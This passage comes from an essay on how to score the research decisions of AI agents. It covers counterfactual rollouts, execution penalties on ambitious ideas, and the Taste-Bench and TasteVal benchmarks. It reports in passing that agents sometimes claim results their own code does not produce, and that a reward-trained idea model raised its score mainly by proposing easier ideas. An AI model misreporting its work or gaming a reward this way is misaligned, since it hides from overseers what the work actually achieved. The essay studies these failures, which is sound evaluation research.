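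Critics also point out that a friend who knows the professor's habits should advise her to decline. Some possibilists agree about the advice but deny that it shows what she ought to do. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Likewise, a score can be good advice for an agent without showing whether the research idea is good.

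The main objection to actualism is that it lets people, like the professor, escape a duty merely because they are disposed to neglect it. Jackson and Pargetter reply that she also ought to agree and write the review, taken as a single option. She can still do everything she ought, although this requirement looks incompatible with the requirement to decline. If she did agree and write the review, agreeing would no longer lead to no review, and the reason for declining would disappear.

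This reply assumes a definite fact about what she would do. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a professor who is very unlikely to write the review but might. Even if she agrees and writes it, she was unlikely to, so the reason for declining remains. The post concludes that she simply ought to decline.

Language-model agents are probabilistic in the same way. If the professor has a 10 percent chance of writing the review, agreeing is worth 0.3 and declining is worth 1, whether or not the professor ends up writing it. Likewise, a negative decision score can still be correct when one run in a branch succeeds spectacularly.

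The objection that the score excuses an agent's weaknesses is fair if someone reads the score as a measure of research judgment. An agent gets a positive score for avoiding a promising direction if it would have written faulty code for it. If the agent had taken that direction, an evaluator who scored every decision would also have marked down the faulty code, but if it always avoids the direction, nobody sees that it writes such code badly.

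The choice of alternatives can cause a similar problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill if he did not gamble. Gambling looks right compared with what he would otherwise do, although going to work is better still. Counterfactual Rollout Replay compares actions in this way, because its alternatives come from the agent's own policy. A mediocre action can therefore score high if the agent's other ideas are worse.

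In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter say that to decide whether someone ought to do a particular thing, we should compare it with what they would do instead, but to decide what they ought to do overall, we should compare all the specific actions open to them. The same distinction matters for a research score, because "better than what the agent would otherwise have tried" is a much weaker claim than "the best direction available".

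### Securitism, a middle view

Securitists hold that a person's options are the courses of action the person can ensure now. They treat later failings as fixed only if no present decision would prevent them. In the original example, the professor will put off the review whatever she decides today, so securitists agree with actualists that she should decline.

The encyclopedia also describes a variant in which she would agree while already intending not to write the review, but would write it if she decided now to do so. Under the simple form of actualism, she should still decline, because she would not in fact write the review if she agreed. Securitists say she should agree and write it, because deciding today to write it is enough to ensure that she does.

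For a research agent, this suggests scoring a direction together with a plan. The evaluator could force the agent to use the new training objective on PFDelta and have it write down how it will proceed, for example by testing the sign of the loss first and returning to tuning if training is still unstable after four hours. The same agent would then carry on with the plan available to it. If the plan prevents a failure, the success should count towards the score, because the agent could have secured it at the decision point. A failure that results from ignoring the plan should count as well.

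Cohen and Timmerman argue in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* that securitism still excuses people whose bad habits no present decision would overcome. Some of its instructions are also bound to be reversed later. Suppose that nothing Alice decides today would make her work on Friday evening. Her best secure plan for the week may then include playing video games that evening. By Friday afternoon she will be able to choose work, which is better, so the instruction will change even if she has done everything right.

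In a project, an evaluator computing a score on Monday can likewise treat a later mistake as settled, while one computing a score at the moment of the mistake treats it as avoidable. The scores do not conflict, because they apply to different decision points. But an evaluator should not tell the agent to make the mistake just because it was forecast on Monday.

Cohen and Timmerman prefer hybridism, which uses more than one sense of "ought". Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes people's shortcomings into account and may recommend a lesser wrong now to prevent a worse one later. Self-continuation answers a practical question of this kind, namely which direction suits the agent a laboratory has. It does not settle whether the rejected direction was the better idea.

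### The score expires when the agent improves

A self-continuation score describes one version of an agent, so a new model, better tools or a larger budget can make the score obsolete. In the A/B example, a modest rise in the success rate per step reversed the ranking of A and B.

Training methods deal with this by continually producing new scores. Counterfactual Rollout Replay collects 256 attempts at a time, scores them with the current model, updates the model and starts again, for about 94 rounds. Li, Zeng and colleagues also collect new failures after each round, because the steps that decide success may shift towards harder decisions as the model improves. On the easiest GAIA questions, their model rose from 46.2 percent to 61.5 percent by the second round and stayed there in the third.

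Repeating every rollout after each upgrade would be too expensive for most research projects. A laboratory can at least save the project state with each score and record the model version, harness, tools and budget that produced it. The first scores to recheck are those where the rejected direction failed in execution and the margin was small. Otherwise, a newer agent given a list of "directions that don't work" from an older agent's rollouts may avoid work it could finish.

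## How heavily are directions penalised that the agent cannot yet execute?

When an agent has to finish its own branches, ambitious directions tend to be penalised most. They usually take more steps than a safe alternative and need code unlike anything already in the project, and their errors take longer to trace. This increases the execution shortfall, so a sound choice can receive a negative decision score.

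Suppose a branch counts as 0 if it never produces a usable result. Its value is then p × v, where p is the probability of a usable result and v is the average result when there is one. Weak execution can lower p through a crash or missed deadline, or lower v through a poor implementation that still runs to the end. An evaluator is less likely to notice a poor implementation than a crash or missed deadline.

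### Good ideas that an agent could not carry out

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) came close to measuring this penalty directly in *ResearchGym*. They took the code behind five papers from leading 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method, and asked an agent built on GPT-5 to beat the best method that remained. In extra runs, they gave the agent a short description of the missing idea, without code or settings. These runs resemble counterfactual rollouts in which the forced direction is already known to be good.

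The table gives the agent's results as a share of the published method's result.

| Task | Average of three runs without the idea | Run with the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Processing materials-science text | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.64 | no valid result |
| Generating extra data for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.02 |

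Knowing the idea seems to have helped the agent on three of the five tasks, although one run per task is weak evidence. The agent with the idea did not beat the best method already in the code on any of the five.

The last row shows how severe the penalty can be. The idea was to train a generator that produces extra experience for a reinforcement learning program. The agent described this correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data. The program earned an average return of 71, compared with 580 when the agent worked without the idea. When the original researchers implemented the same idea, it earned about 4,100, about 700 more than the best existing method. An evaluator who relied on the GPT-5 agent would have recorded the best direction known as a bad choice.

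On the task about learning new classes, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and nothing crashed, but its version reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 86.8 percent for the best existing method and 88.0 for the published one. The agent lowered v here, and the log contains no obvious failure that would explain the low score.

### How often does implementation fail?

Failure rates depend heavily on the model and the task. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent in early 2025 scored 21 percent. On a subset that people also attempted, it scored 27 percent, compared with 41 percent for the people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reports these figures, found no later results for the test.

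In the ordinary ResearchGym runs, the GPT-5 agent got a valid result on the main experiment in 12 of 15 attempts. But it finished only 26.5 percent of the required experiments, and it beat the existing methods once. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finished 62.6 percent when it used the newer GPT-5.2 and had twice the time and money.

By mid-2026, agents' difficulties had partly shifted from writing code to completing and redirecting projects. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.4 failed largely because it left procedures incomplete. In one case, the agent correctly identified what was missing but did not turn the diagnosis into a workable fallback. The frontier agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but struggled to abandon failing approaches and to find new ones after an experiment refuted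 their hypothesis. An agent with these weaknesses might get a bold direction running but still fail to make good use of it.

Some evidence also suggests that the penalty on ambitious work shrinks as models improve. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models improve one component of a machine-learning system in each of 140 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 points, compared with 42.6 for the strongest human methods. The researchers also compared a prompt asking for a new method with one asking for engineering improvements, such as tuning. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did better with the engineering prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with either. However, a prompt does not force a model to take a particular direction, and Lyu and colleagues attribute much of the gap with human methods to the models' poor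 scientific judgment.

Published failure rates can be too low if researchers leave out the hardest tasks. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), whose models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, excludes 15 highly complex tasks because agents rarely produced a valid submission in time. However, all the models in these tests are older than Claude Opus 5.5, the best planner in TasteVal, so current agents probably fail less often.

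### What an agent learns when failure counts as zero

The penalty has a larger effect when the scores determine what an agent tries next. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. One task is to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward is 1 divided by the loss. The other is to improve the training of a small model that solves maths problems, and the reward is the model's accuracy. In both, an idea that fails to run earns 0.

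In the language-model task, the unmodified code has a loss of 3.255, which would score 0.307. The best idea in any of the paper's searches had a loss of 3.141, which scores 0.318. That idea would have to run successfully 96.5 percent of the time to match a change that always runs but improves nothing. In the maths task, the starting accuracy is 48.0 percent and the best is 69.4 percent, so the best idea would have to run only 69 percent of the time. The penalty therefore depends partly on how far a score of zero lies below an ordinary result.

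Si and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. In the language-model task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best reward per round showed no upward trend. Two simple changes, replacing one type of normalisation layer with another and averaging saved copies of the model, made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 at the end. If the ideas that ran scored about as well as the unmodified code, the rise in average reward corresponds to an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63 to 80 percent. The model could have achieved the whole rise by proposing ideas that were easier to run.

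Ideas that followed longer reasoning also failed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning tends to produce more complex ideas.

The number of zeros also depended on the executor. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the maths task, 84 percent produced a result, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. GPT-5 therefore failed on at least half of the ideas that Claude could run. In the language-model task, the figures were 90 and 78 percent. Claude may have written ideas that suited its own way of coding, and the paper does not report how often Claude could implement GPT-5's ideas.

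An imperfect executor does not always push a search towards simple ideas. In another experiment, GPT-5 and the two Claude models each ran an evolutionary search, which keeps ideas that beat the starting code and asks for variants of them. A failed idea wastes one attempt but does not count against similar ideas. The table compares tuning with new algorithms in the language-model task, where a lower loss is better.

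| Model | Tuning, average loss | Tuning, best | New algorithms, average loss | New algorithms, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

New algorithms did worse on average for every model, but they gave the best result for two models and tied for the best on the third. They made up 69 to 91 percent of the ideas, so they had more chances to produce the best result. Because the two experiments used different models, the search method may not explain all of the contrast with Qwen3-30B.

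Si and colleagues acknowledge that their executor could not run many promising ideas, and describe this as noise in the reward. But if mainly complex ideas fail, the reward is biased against them, and repeating the runs with the same executor would not remove that bias.

### Diversity as protection against failed execution

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) found that agents do better when they try different kinds of solution, partly because they are then more likely to find one they can implement. The paper analysed 11,000 runs in which agents built on o3, two gpt-oss models, Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM attempted tasks from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. Agents that planned a wider variety of model types won more medals (correlation 0.57).

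The researchers then told agents built on DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas for each of 22 tasks. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5 to 38.6 percent with one search method and from 47.0 to 38.6 percent with another. The share with at least one valid submission fell from 98 percent to 92 and 90 percent.

Two competitions account for most of the fall in valid submissions and roughly half of the lost medals. Both required agents to convert written text, such as numbers and dates, into its spoken form. The less diverse agents kept trying to use T5, a text-to-text model, and ran out of time. The more diverse agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but succeeded with another approach.

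T5 would get a low score on these tasks in a counterfactual rollout with DeepSeek R1, even though the failed attempts never tested T5. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect implementation to matter less as agents get better at coding, and recommend repeating the experiment with stronger models.

### Taste-Bench and the agents behind its labels

A benchmark can preserve this penalty after the agents that caused it are obsolete. Taste-Bench, which Pan and colleagues published in September 2026, contains 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. In each question, the model under test sees a task and the record of an agent's work up to a decision point, and must pick the better of two directions.

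For 172 of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol read a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, found where they diverged and described both directions in neutral terms. The direction from the successful attempt is the correct answer. The two attempts did not continue from a restored shared state, so they may already have differed in small ways when they diverged. The other 330 questions come from detours, where an agent took one direction, ran into a failure and then completed the task another way. For these, the later direction is the correct answer.

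The researchers began with 4,657 possible decision points, of which 1,809 met GPT-5.6 Sol's rules for a valid question. Four other models then tried to answer from the two descriptions alone. The researchers removed the questions that all four got right, because they were too easy, which left 729. The same four models then read the full record, including the results, and the researchers kept the 502 questions where all four agreed with the label.

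Pan and colleagues tested 14 models, asking each question twice with the options in opposite orders. A model had to be right both times to score, so random guessing would get 25 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average across the two fields, at 59.7 percent. Claude Opus 5 led on the research questions alone, with 64.3 percent.

The correct answers depend on what the recorded agents achieved. The engineering agents used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the research agents used DeepSeek V3 and four older Claude models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the earliest and Claude Opus 4 the strongest. Claude Opus 5 therefore earns marks on the research questions for picking directions that worked for much weaker agents, although the prompt asks for the better technical decision. In the A/B example, A would be the correct answer if the recorded agent completed 80 percent of its steps. A newer model that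 completes 95 percent would lose the mark for choosing B, even though B is better for it.

Some labels do not depend on skill. In one research question, an agent had to find the formula behind a table of numbers. It first tried to explain the remaining error with a straight line, then found that a cosine matched all 1,000 rows. No agent could make the straight line fit to the required accuracy.

Other labels are less certain. In another question, an agent had to repair a language model with damaged word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. The damage had raised the model's loss from about 2.55 to 10.5. Retraining the embeddings lowered the loss to 7.38 in one attempt, and rescaling them lowered it to 10.15 in another. Retraining may be the better direction for any agent, but the label is based on two repairs that were both far from complete.

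### How well do the safeguards work?

Pan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. For the parallel attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had to reject any case where the difference came mainly from a typo, a crash, luck, a missing dependency or the general quality of execution. The later filters also caught some bad labels. In one rejected question, an agent tried to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. A combination of attacks had worked on 80 percent of sample images and a simpler attack on 43 percent, but the simpler attack was labelled the better choice because the combination later ran out of time. The four models did not confirm that label.

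In that case, measurements from before the decision contradicted the label. Without such measurements, the last filter is weaker. The four models are given the final scores and asked which option produced the better outcome, so their agreement confirms the result but not its cause. The rules for detours are also looser, since they require a visible failure, such as an error message, but allow failures of the software environment, which a stronger agent might have fixed.

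Strict rejection also has a drawback. If the older agent crashed while attempting an ambitious direction, removing the question avoids a false label, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can recognise that direction as promising.

Two people reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected. After reading what happened on each side, they could choose the better direction, say that neither was better, or say that the choice did not explain the difference. They chose a direction in 172 of 200 judgments, and 170 of these matched the label. This is good evidence that the labels describe the recorded attempts correctly, but the reviewers had seen the outcomes and could not know how a newer agent would have done.

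The low scores on long-term decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 14 models averaged 62.3 percent on questions where the record already contained a decisive fact. On the 69 questions where the answer would become clear only after more work, they averaged 21.0 percent, which is worse than guessing. Pan and colleagues conclude that models are bad at predicting later work, but labels that reflect how well older agents did that work could also produce low scores. This would affect research questions more, because 29 percent of them are long-term, compared with 9 percent of the engineering questions.

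### The advice experiment

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the labels help an agent that had no part in producing them. They gave a fixed executor, Qwen3.6-27B, 41 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It solved 6 tasks (14.6 percent) without advice and 16 (39.0 percent) with notes describing the better direction at each decision point.

The labels are therefore useful beyond the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents that made the recordings. But the executor is probably a smaller model than those agents, while the concern about the research questions is whether labels from weak recorded agents are useful for strong new ones. The experiment included no research tasks.

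The gain also combines several kinds of help. Some notes contain specific information about the task. For example, one is an instruction to replace a test's search for the phrase "PKCS#11 HSM keys" with a more general check. The notes also come with instructions to run the relevant tests and fix any failures before submitting. These instructions alone could raise the success rate, but Pan and colleagues report no control with only the instructions, and none with deliberately wrong advice.

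The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to choose the directions, and it chose correctly at 77 of 98 decision points. With its advice, the executor solved 33.7 percent of the tasks, only about five percentage points less than with fully correct advice. The gap may be this small because the 21 wrong choices concerned minor decisions, or because much of the benefit came from the instructions.

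### Separating "worse" from "not executable yet"

An evaluator can reduce the penalty by finding out why a branch failed before judging the idea. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu et al., 2026) introduces SAGE, a research agent that does this. If an experiment produces no measurement, SAGE first repairs the code. If the measurement is disappointing, a language model proposes three to five explanations, a separate critic rates them against the evidence, and a fixed rule determines whether to change the method, the experimental design or the hypothesis.

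SAGE obtained usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, while an agent that wrote a single reflection after each failure obtained them for 5. So on at least six topics, a zero from the simpler agent would have come from a fault that better recovery could overcome.

Evaluators can also classify failures after the fact. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 45 failure patterns in 800 runs by eight agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and sorts them by research stage and underlying cause. An automated judge that could inspect the code, logs and data agreed with human experts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on specific patterns and 0.83 on broad causes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that saw only the transcript scored 0.53 and 0.62. Access to the files matters because an agent may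 report a result that its own code does not produce.

Such classifications are less reliable for single runs. In the materials-science study, automated and expert labels agreed only moderately, so the researchers used them to describe overall trends. A decision score may rest on a handful of runs, so one wrong label can change the conclusion. In the ResearchGym task about learning new classes, for example, a reviewer who saw a faithful implementation with low accuracy would probably blame the idea, although the published version beat every existing method.

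Discarding the failed runs doesn't solve the problem either. In the A/B example, it would give A a value of 1 and B a value of 3 for every agent, however rarely the agent finished B. Also, some ideas fail because they are inherently unstable, and those failures should count against them.

Reporting p and v alongside the score is more informative. Suppose all ten tuning runs on PFDelta work and cut the loss by an average of 20 percent. Only two of ten runs with a new objective work, but those two cut it by 60 percent. If a failed run counts as no improvement, the new objective averages 12 percent and scores −8 points against tuning. The evaluator should report that score with the two successes out of ten, and describe the new objective as "not executable yet" for this agent and budget. "Worse" would be right if most of the runs had tested the objective properly and still cut the loss by less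 than tuning did.

A later agent can then rescore the branches in the "not executable yet" group. If the newer agent gets a direction working and the direction still loses, the case against the idea is stronger. If the direction wins, the old label reflected the earlier agent's inability to execute it. Taste-Bench's research runs come from public transcripts, so rescoring them would mean rebuilding the project at each decision point and then running both directions again.

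Supporters of a bad idea could also use the label to defend it indefinitely by blaming every failure on the agent. One safeguard is to have the same agent implement a published method of similar difficulty. Lyu and colleagues apply a related check to their benchmark, accepting a task only after every existing method reproduces its published performance. If the agent can reproduce the comparison method but repeatedly gets poor results from the new idea, weak execution is a less convincing explanation for those results.

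## What does a fixed or stronger reference agent add?

An evaluator who suspects that weak execution has ruined a good direction can have a more capable agent do the work in one of two ways. In reference continuation, the stronger agent takes over completely, including the later research decisions. With a fixed executor, the stronger agent only implements and runs experiments, while the agent under test still decides what to try next and interprets the results.

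### The two designs in the A/B example

Suppose four of the ten steps in direction B are research judgments, such as deciding whether an early result justifies continuing, and the other six are implementation. The single step in direction A is also implementation. The agent under test succeeds at 80 percent of each kind of step, and a stronger agent succeeds at 95 percent.

If the stronger agent only executes, B is worth 3 × 0.80^4 × 0.95^6, or about 0.90, and A is worth 0.95. If it also makes the decisions, B is worth 3 × 0.95^10, or about 1.80, and A is still worth 0.95. The table also includes self-continuation and the unusual case where the stronger agent decides and the agent under test executes.

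| Later judgments | Implementation | Value of A | Value of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | Tested agent | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| Tested agent | Stronger agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Stronger agent | Tested agent | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Stronger agent | Stronger agent | 0.95 | 1.80 | +0.85 |

The executor removes most of B's disadvantage, but the agent under test has only a 41 percent chance of getting all four judgments right, so A still scores slightly higher. With this executor, B would match A if the agent got about 81 percent of its judgments right.

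The total change from the first row to the last is about 1.3, but it can't be split uniquely between implementation and judgment. Better implementation adds about 0.4 if it comes first and about 1.0 if better judgment is already in place, because B succeeds only if every step of both kinds succeeds.

Under full takeover, two agents that pick the same direction from the same saved state get the same score, even if one programs much worse. With a fixed executor, their scores can still differ, because one may interpret the later results better. Full takeover therefore suits grading a single choice, while a fixed executor suits grading research judgment throughout a project.

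Full takeover needs less compute than self-continuation when many agents face the same decision, because the evaluator can reuse the rollouts. With ten agents, two directions and four runs per direction, self-continuation takes 80 runs and full takeover takes 8. For complete twelve-hour runs on PFDelta, that is 7,680 GPU-hours compared with 768. A fixed executor doesn't reduce the number of runs, because each agent still has to make its own later decisions.

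Having a stronger agent take over can be unfair to an agent that expects to finish its own work. A is a sensible choice for an agent that completes 80 percent of its steps, but it scores −0.85 if the stronger agent finishes both branches. Before the agent chooses, the evaluator should tell it who will carry on.

### How TasteVal divides the work

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, uses a fixed executor. The model under test, the Researcher, reads the task and the data, searches the web and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher sees the report but not the code, and proposes the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher can think for any length of time between experiments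 without using GPU time.

The benchmark's tasks are secret, but the paper includes a sample task that the benchmark does not use. The Researcher must choose training text for a small language model, selecting 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first asks for a simple baseline with an equal share for each language and no filtering, repeating the Zulu and Basque texts because there are too few of them. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model and reports the loss for each language. The Researcher then decides whether to filter the text next or change the balance between languages.

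Rules keep the Coder's judgment out of the results. The Coder may not change a setting that the Researcher specified, run variants of its own, explain a result or suggest a next step. If a description lacks an important detail, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and report what was missing. One language model screens the Researcher's descriptions and rejects those that are too vague or that dictate code. Another screens the Coder's reports for advice and scores on the hidden test data.

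Other executors have more freedom. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the executor must follow the direction of each idea but can choose the specific architecture and training settings. On PFDelta, an agent might propose adding the power-balance loss to the training objective without saying how much weight to give it. Such an executor could find a weight that works, and the agent would get credit for a decision it didn't make. Under TasteVal's rules, the proposal would go back to the agent for more detail.

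Lyu and colleagues reduce the role of engineering without a second agent. In MLS-Bench, an agent can edit only the component under study, such as the training objective. The benchmark restricts shared settings such as batch size and the number of passes through the data, and it limits the model's size where the agent can change the model, so the agent cannot score well just by training longer or building a bigger network. The agent still writes the code for its own method, so its programming skill still affects the score.

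### Measuring research judgment in GPU hours

To get a human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. The experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets. The Coder was not told whether a person or a model had written its instructions. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

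The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time two runs need to reach the same score. If the expert uses the full 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2, even if the model later scores much higher. When the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

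This rule counts the weaker run's whole budget, including any hours at the end that brought no improvement, so the multiplier can overstate how much faster the model worked. An expert who reached their final score at hour 25 and then got stuck would still count as needing 40 hours, and a model that reached the same score at hour 20 would get a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.25.

Each model attempted each task six times. The researchers combined the multipliers with a geometric mean, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. The table gives some of the results. Its last column rescales the final scores so that a deliberately simple solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1.

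| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 percent range | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human attempts | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

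Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole range lies above the human baseline. It reached the experts' scores much sooner than they did but finished only slightly ahead. The baseline is demanding because it uses the best human attempt on each task, while a model's figure averages all six of its attempts. However, the tasks give quick and reliable feedback, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

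### Whole runs and single decisions

The multiplier of 2.30 reflects everything Claude Opus 5.5 decided in a run, which included about 24 proposed experiments on average. The advantage might come from one excellent early choice or from many slightly better ones. A strong run can also contain poor habits. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the best runs began by measuring how much results varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any improvement from a single experiment that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was above 1.

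An evaluator could use the same setup to test single decisions by restoring a run at a decision point, forcing one of two experiment descriptions, and letting the same Researcher and Coder finish the run. The restored state would have to include the Coder's workspace, because code from earlier experiments stays there throughout a run and can make one direction easier than the other. A rollout starting at hour 10 would have 30 GPU-hours left, so four rollouts for each of the two directions would take up to 240 GPU-hours.

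TasteVal never hands the later research decisions to another agent, so it provides no direct evidence about full takeover.

### Does separating the roles change the result?

A Researcher that never sees the code might miss things that a programmer would notice. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, six times on each task. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked as Researcher with a second copy of itself as Coder. The ratio of the paired multiplier to the solo one is 1.05, with a 95 percent range of 0.69 to 1.67. Separating the roles made no detectable difference, but the data are also consistent with it lowering the multiplier by about 30 percent or raising it by about 65 percent.

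When it worked alone, the agent carried out roughly three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase chance improvements on the validation data. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the agent working alone used a higher reasoning setting than the Coder did.

Even a precise result for Claude Opus 4.8 would not establish how the separation affects weaker models. When one model fills both roles, its programming skill is nearly the same with or without the separation, so the check mostly measures the effect of communicating through descriptions and reports. For o1 or GPT-4, the separation also replaces the model's own programming with Claude Opus 4.8's, which should help.

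Communication may be harder for a weaker model. Screening rejected about 16 of the roughly 85 experiments GPT-4 proposed per run, but fewer than one in 23 for Claude Opus 4.8. A weak model might gain from having a better programmer but lose from having to write complete instructions, and a test of Claude Opus 4.8 can't show which effect is larger. Models stronger than the Coder might program better themselves. Also running o1 and Claude Opus 5.5 without the Coder would show whether the effect of the separation changes with the model's skill.

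Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different Coder could change the multipliers. Their sensitivity analysis varies the comparison runs, the statistical method and the time budget, but not the Coder. Cutting every run off at 10 hours left the order of the models almost unchanged (rank correlation at least 0.97), and Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all budgets from 10 hours up.

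In the A/B example, a new Coder could reverse the ranking of two Researchers even if neither Researcher changed. Suppose one always picks A, and the other always picks B and gets 90 percent of its later judgments right. With a Coder that completes 80 percent of its steps, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.52. With a Coder that completes 95 percent, they score 0.95 and 1.45.

### How much of research taste does this cover?

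Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance and measures the other two abilities. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a broader test that includes choosing what to read and which problems to pursue. They gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of human researchers in both the papers they cited and the ideas they proposed.

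The two findings are compatible because a model can be efficient at improving a given number and still choose different problems than researchers do. Like other comparisons with published work, *IdeaTaste* gives no credit for ideas that nobody pursued. TasteVal can give credit for an unpopular idea if it works, but only on a problem that someone else has chosen.

Success in TasteVal also depended little on new ideas. A language model classified 540 final submissions from 18 models by how much they departed from published methods. Better runs more often combined several known methods or modified one, but no submission contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions also consisted of known methods, or combinations and modifications of them. The benchmark is therefore evidence about efficient experimentation on well-defined problems, but it leaves the ability to invent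 a new method largely untested.

### Crossing choices with continuation policies

A single reference agent shows which direction is better when that agent completes it. In a crossed design, several agents each choose a direction from the same saved state, so that earlier work does not affect the comparison. The evaluator then has each of several continuation policies complete every chosen direction.

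The next table applies this to the earlier example, including direction C, which needs one step and yields 3.

| Forced direction | Agent with 80 percent success carries on | Agent with 95 percent success carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.32 | 1.80 |
| C | 2.40 | 2.85 |

The decision scores come from comparing directions within a column. An interaction is a change in the gap between two directions when a different agent carries on. The gap between C and A grows from 1.60 to 1.90, which changes the size of the decision score but not its sign. The gap between B and A goes from −0.48 to +0.85, so the better choice depends on who carries on. Averaging the two columns would put B ahead by about 0.18, which matches neither agent's result. An evaluator who finds such a reversal should report the columns separately.

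Suppose instead that each direction does best when the agent that chose it carries on. Each agent may know its own strengths and pick directions that suit them, or agents may work better with their own code and notes than with unfamiliar work. Adding a third agent that made neither choice would show which direction is better for an outsider, but it would not fully separate these explanations. The evaluator could also force each agent to carry out the other's choice from the same starting files, so that neither has to take over unfamiliar code. An agent that still does worse with the other's choice is probably better suited to its own direction.

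Si and colleagues ran part of a crossed design. They had GPT-5 try to implement Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas, and it succeeded with fewer of them than Claude had, but they did not have Claude try GPT-5's ideas. If Claude could implement most of those too, it would be the better executor overall, and using a fixed executor would be fair. If Claude struggled with them, each model would be better at implementing its own ideas, and a fixed executor would favour some agents over others.

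The match can also depend on the task. When GPT-5 implemented ideas from different models, Claude's ideas had the lowest success rate in the maths task and the highest in the language-model task. One trial on one kind of project is therefore weak evidence that an executor treats all agents alike.

Detecting an interaction takes a lot of compute. With K runs in each of four cells and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√K, about 1.4 times that of an ordinary decision score. An 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of size σ takes about 32 runs per cell, or 128 in total, while a decision score of the same size takes 32 in total. On PFDelta, 128 full runs would take 12,288 GPU-hours. It would take less compute to score every decision with one reference agent and run all four cells only where the two directions seem to need very different skills.

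### Reference agents go out of date

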